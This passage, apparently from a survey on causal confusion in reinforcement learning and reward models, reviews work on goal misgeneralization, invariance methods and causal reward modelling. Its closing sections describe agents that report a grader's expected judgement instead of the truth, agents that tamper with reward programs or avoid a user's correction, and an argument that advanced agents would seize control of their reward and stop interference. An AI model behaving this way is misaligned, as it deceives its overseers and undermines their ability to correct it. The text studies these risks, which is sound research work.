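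Each puzzle has five variables, one of them hidden. An arrow between two variables can raise the value of the second, lower it, or be absent, which gives 59,049 possible graphs. In each of the first four steps, the agent picks a visible variable, sets it to 5 and sees what happens to the others. In the last step, the environment sets one visible variable to −5, and the agent must pick the variable that will now have the highest value. Its reward is the value of the variable it picks. On average, an agent that picks at random earns −1.25, and one that only avoids the variable set to −5 earns 0. To do better, an agent has to work out the effects of setting a variable to −5 from experiments that only set variables to 5.

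The agent is a small recurrent network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on 408 graphs that it had not seen in training, even in relabelled form. They froze its weights during testing, so it had to hold anything it learned about a graph in its short-term memory. They trained eight copies of each kind of agent and compared three kinds of evidence.

Some agents could only select observations, such as a case in which a given variable happened to be 5. Even these earned more than the best possible player that knew all the correlations but nothing about causes (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵). They did better only when the variable that the environment changed had causes of its own. Only then can observing a variable at some value and setting it to that value lead to different predictions about the other variables. Agents that could intervene did only marginally better than these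 agents overall (p = 0.06), but clearly better when a hidden variable influenced both the changed variable and another one (p = 10⁻⁵). Agents that chose their own interventions also did better than agents whose interventions were random, so they had learned which experiments were useful.

The agents that only observed probably succeeded because the puzzles follow a rule. Dasgupta and colleagues generated the graphs so that arrows run only one way along a fixed order of the variables. An agent that has seen many puzzles can learn this rule and then tell which of two correlated variables could be the cause. If so, the agents' success doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because training on many problems supplied the kind of assumption that the theorem requires.

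In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent only to predict what an expert would do, without trial and error. In each recording, the expert changes all five variables of a new graph one by one, then makes the change that will most increase a given target. The agent can follow the same procedure in a new graph. Its experiments then give it the same information the expert had, so in principle it can choose the best change.

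To check that the agent had learned more than a list of known connections, the researchers removed from training every graph in which variable D influenced variable E, even indirectly. They then tested the agent on graphs where D was the strongest influence on E, and it earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever change had produced the highest value of the target. In another test with ten variables, the agent was given a cue showing which five mattered, and it experimented correctly on sets of five that it had never seen together.

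Lampinen and colleagues conclude that passive data can include the results of interventions as well as observations. A scientific paper, for example, reports experiments that its reader did not perform. The agent must still be able to experiment when it is in use, and the graphs in these tests are small and have no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues also expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

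In both projects, the agents receive the goal and learn how their world works. A cue indicates which variable to increase, or the rules make the reward equal to the chosen variable's value. An agent with these skills could discover whether the lamp triggers the dispenser. But if it had been trained to reach coins that always stood at walls, its skill at experiments would help only if it could later move a coin and still see a correct reward.

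One of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments deals with a tie between features. In training, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the agent could not tell from the reward which difference mattered. The agent had to copy an expert and also predict short English explanations that mentioned only one of the three features. In the test, each object was unusual in a different way. Agents trained on explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unusual shape, and those trained on explanations about texture tended to choose the one with the unusual texture. The explanations therefore broke the tie, which the demonstrations alone could not do. This method required someone who already knew the intended feature, and it would have worked equally well for an unintended one.

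### Does more data remove causal confusion?

Large language models learn mainly by predicting a large, fixed collection of text. Kirk and Krueger (2022) argue in the Alignment Forum post *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* that enlarging the model and the collection may not eliminate causal confusion. Their example is a person who wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun shines. A model that sees the clothes and the purchases, but not the weather, may treat shorts as a cause of buying ice cream. Its predictions will often be correct, but if its task is to sell more ice cream, recommending shorts won't help.

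They suppose that someone in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time in sunshine and 25% of the time otherwise. How well shorts predict ice cream then depends on the climate. To complete the example, let people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 10% of other days. In a place where 80% of days are sunny, 97% of the days with shorts are sunny days, and

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.88

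In a place where only 20% of days are sunny, the same calculation gives 0.68. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both places, without being told which is which, arrives at 0.83. This is wrong in both, and more data in the same proportions will not change it. (Kirk and Krueger weight the percentages by how often the sun shines overall, rather than how often it shines when people wear shorts. Their conclusion is the same either way, because both depend on the climate.)

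Kirk and Krueger infer that diverse data aren't enough unless the data are labelled by source or match the setting where the model will be used. They add that a model trained to predict will encounter unfamiliar situations as soon as it starts to act, because its own actions create them.

One reply is that a model can discover hidden variables, for example by inferring the sun when the data also mention sunscreen. Kirk and Krueger answer that only labels or interventions could confirm that the model has inferred the right variable and the right values. Someone who wants to intervene on the variable needs that confirmation, but prediction requires less. If the text names the town or the temperature, the model can give a different answer for each place. So the claim that diverse data can't help holds only when nothing in the context reveals the hidden cause.

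Another commenter expects larger models to drop false connections because the true structure compresses the data better. This should happen when a false connection leads to errors that the true structure avoids. But the argument gives no reason to prefer the coin to the wall, since neither leads to errors in training.

Commenters also point out that people learn much of what they know about causes from books, and that training data contain many such books. Kirk and Krueger accept that models will probably learn to talk about causes the way people do, but they are more sceptical that this would make a model's own reasoning robust. They think the most important open question is whether further training after the prediction stage removes the confusion. If that training again uses fixed data, they expect the model to replace the old misleading correlations with new ones. They are less sure about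 training in which the model acts and sees the consequences.

In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to imitate people playing 3D video games, on up to about 7,000 hours of play. The networks predict the player's next action from the screen and the player's past actions, so they can simply continue what the player was doing. To measure how much the predictions depended on the images, the researchers replaced some of them with images from other scenes of the same game, left the past actions unchanged and recorded how much the predictions changed. The predictions depended more on the images in larger networks and with more data, except with the smallest amount of data.

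The measure shows that larger networks make more use of the screen, but not whether they use the right things on it, because a network that followed a misleading object would also score well.

A smaller experiment by Yue and colleagues uses the brake light again. The network's inputs are whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on a moment ago, and three random numbers. Deeper networks learned more quickly to brake for the obstacle and ignore the light. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, although a simple weighted sum would have solved the task, so the result depended on the network as well as the data.

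However, the data in this experiment did distinguish the two features. The expert brakes in the one moment when an obstacle has appeared but the brake light is still off, and doesn't brake in the one moment when the obstacle has gone but the light is still on. These moments are rare, and larger or deeper networks may be better at learning from them. That would be an advantage of scale, but Kirk and Krueger's argument is about causes that the model can't observe.

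### Features with a stable link to the reward

Kirk and Krueger acknowledge that labels showing where data come from would help. Invariance methods use such labels to look for features whose relation to the outcome is the same everywhere. Suppose the coin in CoinRun is at the wall in 90% of levels from source A and 60% of levels from source B. An agent that runs to the wall and ignores coins elsewhere then gets the reward in 90% of levels from A and 60% from B, while an agent that touches the coin gets it every time in both. Reaching the wall predicts the reward well, but its reliability differs between the sources, so an invariance method should reject it.

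Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed the best-known version, invariant risk minimization, in 2019. It trains a function Φ that extracts features and a predictor w that uses them. With Rₑ for the average error in environment e, the objective is

minimize Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over all training environments e

subject to: w is the best predictor on top of Φ in every one of these environments separately

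Ordinary training uses only the first line. The second line rules out the wall, because the best prediction from the wall is 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B, and no single w can give both. The second line is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty for each environment in which a small change to w would reduce the error.

In the main demonstration of invariant risk minimization, a network classified handwritten digits. Colour was a better clue than shape in training but was misleading in the test. With ordinary training, the network scored about 17% in the test, and with invariant risk minimization it scored about 67%. The best possible score using shape alone was 75%.

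Zhang, Lyle and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2020, in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. In a block MDP, a few underlying variables determine everything that matters, and the agent receives rich observations, such as images, that each reveal the values of those variables. The method uses several environments that share the same underlying rules but look different. It searches for variables that predict the reward equally well in all the environments, then for variables that predict those, and so on. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this probably recovers the variables that cause the agent's future reward and leaves out the rest.

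Later work weakened the case for these methods. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analysed when the objective finds the right features. In the linear case, it needs more training environments than there are dimensions of misleading features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses only misleading features can satisfy the condition and have a lower error than the correct one. In the non-linear case, they construct a predictor that nearly satisfies the practical penalty. On test data that don't closely resemble the training data, which the method was meant to handle, this predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained one.

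Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of invariant risk minimization, compared such methods with ordinary training on seven collections of images in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). When they tuned ordinary training with equal care, it did as well as the specialized methods, so the advantage reported for those methods earlier may have come from unequal tuning. The comparison covers image classification, so it doesn't show how well the methods would work for agents that choose their own data. The results on the 12 Atari games don't show this either, because the method that succeeded there corrects for hidden influences on an expert and doesn't look for stable features.

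Like ordinary training, invariance methods need varied levels. They can reject the wall only if the coin is somewhere else in some levels, and more often in one source than in another. Ordinary training can learn from such levels too, and minimax regret training selects them more often. If the coin is at the wall in every level from both sources, the wall and the coin are equally stable, and the objective favors neither.

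### Keeping several goals and asking

When nothing in training separates the coin from the wall, an agent can still avoid committing to either. One version of De Haan and colleagues' repair does this by collecting the situations in which policies with different masks disagree most, asking the expert what to do there, and keeping the mask that best predicts the answers. In the hill and hopper tasks, this required far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about the situations an imitator gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of questions for the hill and tens of thousands for the hopper. In the Atari games, asking the expert did not help, possibly because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

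Lee, Yao and Finn developed a more general form in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). Their network has several outputs, called heads, which are all trained to fit the labelled data but to make different predictions on unlabelled examples from the new situation. One head might learn to follow the coin and another to follow the wall. A person then labels a few examples on which the heads disagree, and the system keeps the head that gets them right. A few labels are enough because they are only used to select among heads that are already trained. But the method requires unlabelled examples that include coins away from walls, and one of the heads must have learned the intended goal.

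In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues tested an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) on CoinRun. They report that it overcame the misgeneralization without any new information about reward in the changed levels. Without that information, the evidence still fits both goals, so an agent can succeed only through an added assumption about which goal is more likely or by acting in a way that serves both. An agent in CoinRun can serve both by collecting the coin on its way to the wall, but an agent that has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line can serve only one.

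To ask for help, an agent must first notice that there is something to ask about. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent call on an expert in unfamiliar situations, and compared several rules for when it should do so. Help consistently improved the agent's performance, but when the rule relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made its mistake. In further tests, that internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all. This may explain the late requests, because an agent that does not represent the coin cannot tell when it is in the wrong place.

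## Do reward models trained on human judgements pick up causes or correlates?

In most of the mazes and video games, a program computed the reward correctly, and the only uncertainty was what the agent would learn from it. Nobody can write such a program for a task like giving a helpful answer. Designers instead train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two pieces of behaviour a person would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. The reward model may learn to score a feature that merely correlated with the behaviour people preferred, in which case even an agent that pursues its reward perfectly will pursue the wrong thing.

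### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A person looks at two recordings of behaviour, or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the choice between A and B depends on their rewards r as follows:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

For a recording, r(B) is the sum of the rewards at each step. The probability of picking B depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If they are equal, the person picks B half the time, and if B's reward is higher by 2, the person picks B 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

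This procedure takes no account of why people preferred B. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a data set in which the longer answer wins 80% of the comparisons. A reward model that measures only length then predicts 80% of them correctly. Its best fit scores the longer answer higher by ln 4, or about 1.39, because that difference gives a probability of 0.8. A confident opening phrase, or an irrelevant object that happens to appear in successful recordings, can raise the predicted reward in the same way.

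Length may predict people's choices because longer answers tend to contain more of what people want. But people may also favour an answer simply because it is long. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, represent this possibility with a direct causal arrow from length to the human label. In that case length is a cause of the judgement, though not one the designers want to reward.

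Liu and colleagues prove that if such a feature is perfectly correlated with quality, the comparisons can't show whether the feature has any influence of its own. The coin and the wall in CoinRun are correlated in the same way.

### Accurate reward models that produce bad behaviour

Real preference data are rarely so extreme, and a reward model can be tested on comparisons it hasn't seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that passing this test doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the correct reward. They used simulated robots whose correct reward was known. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

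The researchers recorded a skilled policy with varying amounts of random actions mixed in, and a program chose between the recordings according to the correct reward. They trained a reward model on 52,326 of these choices, then used its predictions to train a new policy.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on correct reward |
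|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Despite the low success rates, reinforcement learning did optimize the learned reward. In Reacher, the reward model gave the unsuccessful policy a score of 45.0 and the successful one only 3.4.

The reward model gave high reward to a folded arm spinning very fast. In the recordings, speed and reward were slightly correlated, so the model had learned to give a small bonus for speed. The recorded arms never spun as fast as the trained one, and at the trained arm's speed the bonus exceeded the reward for touching the target.

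The Feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, and even behind it. In most recordings the spoon approached from the front, and the reward model had learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two are equivalent in front of the face. But if a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth is at +10, one 10 centimetres behind it is at −10, which earns a higher reward than 0, the position of the mouth itself.

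The correct reward in Feeding does depend partly on the spoon's position, so the reward model had learned to use a real cause but got its effect wrong. Removing irrelevant features from the model's input therefore didn't help. In Reacher, the correct reward doesn't depend on the joint angles or the speed of rotation, and the arm performed much better as Tien and colleagues removed more of these distractors. Accuracy on new comparisons improved only slightly, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem.

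Real people also make inconsistent choices. The researchers simulated people who choose at random when two recordings are nearly as good, who give less weight to early events, who skip pairs in which both recordings are bad, or who choose wrongly 10% of the time. The reward models' accuracy stayed high, but the resulting policies got much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

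The robot failed most visibly when a cause was hidden from the reward model. In one version of Feeding, the reward model couldn't observe the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had full information. A policy trained on the correct reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot itself didn't need to see the food.

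These results have a common explanation. The test comparisons come from the same kind of recording as the training data, but reinforcement learning trains the agent to do whatever scores highest, which moves it towards situations where the reward model overestimates the reward. In one experiment, a larger reward model was closer to the correct reward than a smaller one on the recorded situations (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on situations the trained policy reached (0.707 against 0.598).

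Tien and colleagues tried to keep the agent close to the recorded situations by adding a penalty for leaving them, calculated by another network. The agent learned to exploit that network too, and performance fell further. The problem also remained after 50 rounds of collecting new preferences about the agent's latest behaviour and retraining. More data did mostly correct the reward model in a fourth task, in which a simulated cheetah runs forwards, probably because the correct reward there depends almost entirely on speed. The reward models in these experiments were small, and every preference came from a program.

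### Asking for the most informative comparisons

Extra preferences may help more if they are chosen well. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) test this in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, where the reward model learns from a fixed collection of recordings. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, consists of six tasks on a grid, most of which involve walking to a goal. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Recorded agents that reach the goal stop there, so calm water accompanies success, and a reward model that scores calm water will reward an agent for standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the misleading feature is the goal's usual location or the key's usual colour, which holds in 90% of training environments.

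At most 10% of the recordings show poor performance, because in practice people avoid collecting costly failures. That makes the most useful recordings, such as an agent standing still in the wrong place, rare. The proposed remedy, IMPEC, looks for them:

1. Keep a probability distribution over the reward model's weights, which represents many reward models that fit the answers so far.
2. Select the recording whose place in a ranking would reduce this uncertainty most.
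3. Ask a person to compare it with recordings already in the ranking until its place is clear.
4. Add every comparison that follows from that place. If the recording ranks fifth, it is worse than the four above it and better than all those below.

IMPEC raised the average return from 8.70 to 17.65 with the same number of questions in a task where the agent has to cross a row of lava. Most of the gain came from the reward model ending up relying on the misleading feature less often. The evidence is fairly weak, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each method five times, and the advantage was clearly significant in only one of the six tasks. In a further test with 25 runs of each method, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times (p = 0.082).

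The ordinary method became as consistent as IMPEC when it received ten times as many comparisons. The recordings therefore did contain enough information to tell the features apart, and IMPEC needed fewer comparisons to find it. IMPEC's efficiency also makes it vulnerable to mistakes, since one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place and generate many wrong comparisons. The experiments used little noise.

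### Answers to the wrong question

A simple way to vary preference data for language models is to shuffle the answers. Liu and colleagues add answers to each question that people or models wrote for other questions. They label an answer written for the question as better than one that wasn't, and label two answers from other questions as a tie. Nobody has to write anything new or identify which features are misleading.

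In the original data, the longer answer won about 60% of the time. After shuffling, a long answer loses to a short one whenever the long one is off topic, so length no longer predicts the winner well. On RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons for reward models, accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gain was largest for difficult chat questions (from 51.54% to 65.57%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. A language model trained with the new reward model wrote answers 29% shorter. With length taken into account, it won 52.49% of comparisons against GPT-4, up from 33.46%.

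Changing the question while leaving both answers alone is an intervention, like moving the cheese, so this variety already provides some causal information. But it separates only some features. A reward model could learn to check which answer is on topic and, if both are, to prefer the longer one, much as the mouse goes to the upper right and then looks for cheese. The shorter answers suggest that the reward model didn't rely on such a rule alone. But shuffling never produces two answers that differ only in whether they are true.

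### Pairs that differ in one respect

Causal reward modelling tries to produce exactly such pairs. Ideally, one set of pairs changes only a feature that should matter, such as accuracy, and teaches the reward model to prefer the better version. Another set changes only a feature that shouldn't matter, such as wording, and teaches it to score both versions equally. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, approximate this with a method called Crome:

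1. A large language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance.
2. It rewrites an existing answer to be better or worse in one of these attributes, changing as little else as possible. For example, it might replace the correct explanation of why the sky is blue with a false one.
3. The better version of each pair counts as the preferred one.
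4. The researchers also place pairs of answers under an unrelated question and label each pair a tie.
5. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

With Δ for the difference between the two predicted rewards and σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), which is the Bradley–Terry probability again, training minimizes the sum of

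−log σ(Δ) for each pair with a preferred answer

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] for each tie

The penalty for a preferred pair shrinks as the better answer's reward rises further above the other's, and the penalty for a tie is smallest when the two rewards are equal (Δ = 0).

The unrelated question in step 4 counters a side effect of rewriting. Making an answer less thorough usually makes it shorter too, so step 2 alone might train the reward model to favour longer answers. Under an unrelated question both versions are useless, but one is still longer, and labelling them a tie trains the model not to reward the extra length. Srivastava and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of paraphrasing an answer and labelling the two versions equal, but a paraphrase can change the content by accident. Reward models trained with any kind of tie did better than one trained only on the pairs from step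 2.

Crome was compared with an ordinary reward model and with one trained with shuffled answers. All three started from the same language model and the same preference data. reWordBench repeats comparisons from RewardBench with changes that should make no difference, such as paraphrases or added irrelevant text.

| Training | New comparisons from the training source | RewardBench | reWordBench |
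|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.55% | 81.22% | 59.97% |
| Shuffled answers | 75.20% | 82.54% | 64.68% |
| Crome | 74.02% | 87.84% | 72.71% |

Crome has no advantage on familiar data, where relying on misleading features still works, but it has a large advantage where that stops working. This is what one would expect if Crome reduces reliance on those features. But when each answer was scored separately, Crome got 65.83% of the difficult chat comparisons right, while shuffling got 69.15%.

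Some of the gain also comes from the language model that writes the pairs. With a weaker model, Crome's lead over shuffling fell from 5.3 to 2.6 percentage points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal design itself helps, which is plausible. But even the weaker model adds knowledge that shuffling doesn't use, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the design from the effect of that knowledge.

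To test how the reward models affect behaviour, the researchers had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.79% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.88%. On a set of harmful requests, raising the number of answers from two to 32 increased the success rate of attacks from 32.18% to 39.39% with Crome and from 32.76% to 42.11% with the ordinary model. Choosing from more answers thus made the results less safe with both reward models, but the increase in successful attacks was smaller with Crome.

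Choosing among 32 ordinary answers is also mild optimization. Tien and colleagues' robots went wrong after a million steps of training, which could produce behaviour unlike anything in the data. Crome's selection results don't show how it would hold up under optimization that strong.

### Penalizing a feature by name

Wang and colleagues train language models by reinforcement learning on their causal reward model. To train the reward model, they choose a feature that shouldn't matter, such as length, group the answers by that feature, and add a penalty when the distribution of predicted rewards differs between groups. They don't use pairs of answers that differ only in that feature, because they consider realistic pairs too hard to make. For instance, it is unclear what a 100-word answer would look like in 50 words.

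If long answers really are better on average, they should get higher rewards on average, but the penalty suppresses this difference too. A second version therefore compares groups separately within the preferred answers and within the rejected ones.

In one test, Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. They then trained language models on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of the questions. The simple penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the second version to 19.78%. They call this a reduction in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth. But the users' suggested answers in this data set are correct, so the experiment shows only that the model used the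 phrase less often. It doesn't test whether the model would contradict a user who is wrong.

The second version sometimes reduced accuracy. In film reviews, where the researchers had linked positive opinions to particular topics, it reduced bias in judgements of reviews that mention music, but accuracy on those reviews fell from 73.98% to 55.73%. The simple penalty removed less of the bias but raised accuracy to 88.35%. On restaurant reviews, both versions reduced bias and improved accuracy.

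A penalty of this kind protects only against features that somebody has named. Combining several reward models does not require naming the features in advance. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper on causality in preference data, cites evidence that this improves robustness but does not eliminate the problem. Models trained on the same comparisons can all learn the same misleading feature.

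Newer methods try to separate wanted from unwanted features inside the network. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the representation of an answer into factors that should determine the reward and factors that shouldn't, and aims to make the reward insensitive to the second group. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a decoder to reconstruct the question from the answer. The lower the reconstruction error, the more the answer presumably addresses the question, and they use this error to adjust the reward model's training. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%.

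The decoder learned more from four answers to each of 20,000 questions than from single answers to 80,000 questions. Answers to the same question share its subject but differ in style, so the decoder can learn to ignore style. Both sets contained 80,000 answers, so the difference came from which features varied and which stayed fixed, as in the mazes.

### Where the list of causes comes from

None of these methods discovers what makes an answer good. In Crome, a language model supplies the list of attributes, and the theory assumes that the true reward depends only on those attributes. If the list contained "confident tone" instead of "factuality", the same procedure would produce a reward model that rewards confidence regardless of errors. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that by "true" causality they mean "the user's belief about what is true".

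The interventions are still causal in that rewriting one attribute and leaving the rest alone breaks correlations in the original comparisons, and the reward model learns which changes should affect its score. However, the method only enforces a specification that someone has already written.

A method for discovering causes might even be the wrong tool for this purpose. If people favour long answers for their length, an accurate causal model of their judgements would include length. Data on people's choices can't determine whether length should be rewarded, so the designers have to decide which influences on human judgement they endorse.

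Reward models can confuse causes with correlates, and which is which can depend on the request. Length is irrelevant to whether an explanation is correct, but it matters when a user asks for a two-sentence summary. Lu and colleagues found a similar problem when they used relevance as a signal. A refusal to help with a harmful request can look off topic, while a dangerous answer addresses the question directly. They therefore switch off the relevance signal when it favours the rejected answer too strongly.

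A list can also be incomplete. If it omits whether an answer admits uncertainty, Crome creates no pairs to teach the value of doing so, and the reward model has to learn it from the original comparisons, where the more confident answer may win. Srivastava and colleagues also leave open whether their method would handle misleading features very different from those its training pairs happen to vary.

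## Does knowing what causes the reward make an agent pursue the intended goal?

The main objection to relying on causal understanding is that an agent can use an accurate model of the world to pursue any goal, even if the model includes what causes the reward. For example, someone who understands chess well enough to win can use the same knowledge to lose on purpose.

This objection also limits what follows from the theorem that an agent able to cope with every change must have learned a causal model. Friedl and colleagues, including Richens and Everitt, who proved the theorem, note that it takes the agent's utility as given. In the example of the two doors, an agent that seeks the cheese switches from the right door to the left when the chance of interference passes 0.375. An agent that avoids the cheese switches from left to right at the same point, so an observer would recover the same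 probabilities from both.

Their lemma that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal when it is ambiguous between two goals (goal-environment ambiguity) has a short proof:

1. Take an agent that is optimal for the wrong goal in every possible situation and whose model of the world is correct.
2. In training, every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the intended goal, so this agent performs optimally.
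3. A training method that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally may therefore return it.
4. In some other situation, every policy that is best for the wrong goal is very bad for the intended one, and the agent follows such a policy competently.

More causal knowledge would not help, because the agent in step 1 already has a correct model. But the proof depends on indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, training may produce either agent. Feedback on behaviour in training can't distinguish the two agents, but feedback based on the network's internal workings might, and Friedl and colleagues suggest developing such methods.

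Agents also tend to correct mistakes in their models more than mistakes in their goals. A mouse that misjudges where a wall is will bump into it and fail to get what it wants, whatever its goal, so it has a reason to revise its model of the maze. A mouse whose goal is to reach the corner will get there, find no cheese, and still have achieved its goal. Nothing in the maze will move that goal towards the intended one unless somebody resumes training with a correct reward.

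### Graders with predictable mistakes

When the reward depends on someone's judgement, a capable agent could learn to match that judgement instead of pursuing the intended goal. Friedl and colleagues study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check. In one of their examples, an agent predicts whether pieces of code are correct and earns a reward when its answer matches a human engineer's judgement. The agent might learn to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer will think. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that predicts the engineer's judgement an evaluation simulator.

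To illustrate when the difference matters, suppose that one piece of code in twenty contains an overflow error, in which a number grows too large for the space the program reserved for it. Suppose also that the agent can always tell whether code is correct.

| Engineer's judgements in training | Average reward for reporting the truth | Average reward for predicting the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Misses every overflow error, otherwise right | 0.95 | 1 |
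| Wrong at random in 5% of cases | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 |

Theorem 5.1 states that if the engineer makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the engineer's judgement differs from its best guess about the truth, as when the engineer misses every overflow error. Causal understanding makes the problem worse here, because the agent needs an accurate model of which errors the engineer misses to earn the last 5% of the reward. It recognizes the overflow error and calls the code correct anyway. Random mistakes don't have this effect, since the agent can't predict them and does best by telling the truth.

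Theorem 5.2 covers an engineer who is always right in training but would be wrong about some other code, perhaps because it contains subtler errors. Honesty and predicting the engineer then earn the same reward in training, so an indifferent training method may return the evaluation simulator. Training only on code that the engineer can check reliably therefore doesn't guarantee honesty.

Theorem 5.1 applies only to optimal agents and makes the same assumptions about the task as the 2024 theorem. If training stops within 0.05 of the highest possible reward, it may produce an honest agent even when the engineer misses every overflow error. But more thorough training would favour the evaluation simulator, and so would minimax regret training, whose guarantee assumes a correct reward.

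Friedl and colleagues also prove that if an agent is capable enough and its observations are sufficient to determine the truth, its honest answers are all true. Rewarding true answers then amounts to rewarding honest ones, but this works only where the grader knows which answers are true.

### The nearest cause of the reward

The correctness of the code affects the reward only by influencing the engineer's judgement, which is the more direct cause. The mouse would be in a similar position if its cheese lay on a sensor plate. When the mouse takes the cheese, the plate sends a signal to a computer, which issues the reward. Consider three interventions:

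- Somebody carries the mouse to the corner while the cheese is elsewhere. No reward arrives.
- Somebody disconnects the plate and lets the mouse take the cheese. No reward arrives.
- Somebody sets off the plate without touching the cheese. The reward arrives.

An agent that uses evidence like this to conclude that the corner doesn't produce the reward, as advocates of causal models hope it will, can reason the same way about the cheese. Taking the cheese brings no reward when the plate is disconnected, and setting off the plate brings a reward without the cheese. If the agent looks for whatever controls its reward most directly, it will settle on the plate or the computer. The cheese also causes the reward, but the causal graph doesn't show that it is the cause the designers had in mind.

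Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can't learn from its observations that it is rewarded for achieving the intended goal. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can hypothesise that its reward is the number on the box or that it is the number the camera sees. To test these hypotheses, it can hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward rises to 1, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. No experiment could refute the hypothesis about the camera, because the reward is whatever the camera reads.

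An agent that plans to maximize its reward then has a reason to take control of the camera and to stop anyone from interfering. In an article for the technology site The Decoder, the researchers conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent has no strong inductive bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. Cohen and colleagues also discuss possible remedies, such as training agents to imitate people or to care only about the near future, and their concerns about each.

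### Reward tampering in causal diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to work out which agents have a reason to interfere with their reward. An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if a chain of arrows in the diagram leads from one of its actions through that variable to the reward. If there is such a chain, whether the agent can gain reward this way depends on the probabilities and reward values involved.

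In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The designers want diamonds, but the program that computes the reward initially rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the program. The agent can also visit two other squares to change the program's settings itself, one for rocks and one for diamonds. A chain of arrows therefore runs from the agent's actions through the program's settings to the reward.

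| How the agent evaluates its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Makes the program reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| By the current program, taking into account that a changed program would change its own later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By the current program, ignoring the effect of changes on its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor changes the settings, and collects diamonds |
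| By the intended reward, which it infers from what the user does | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

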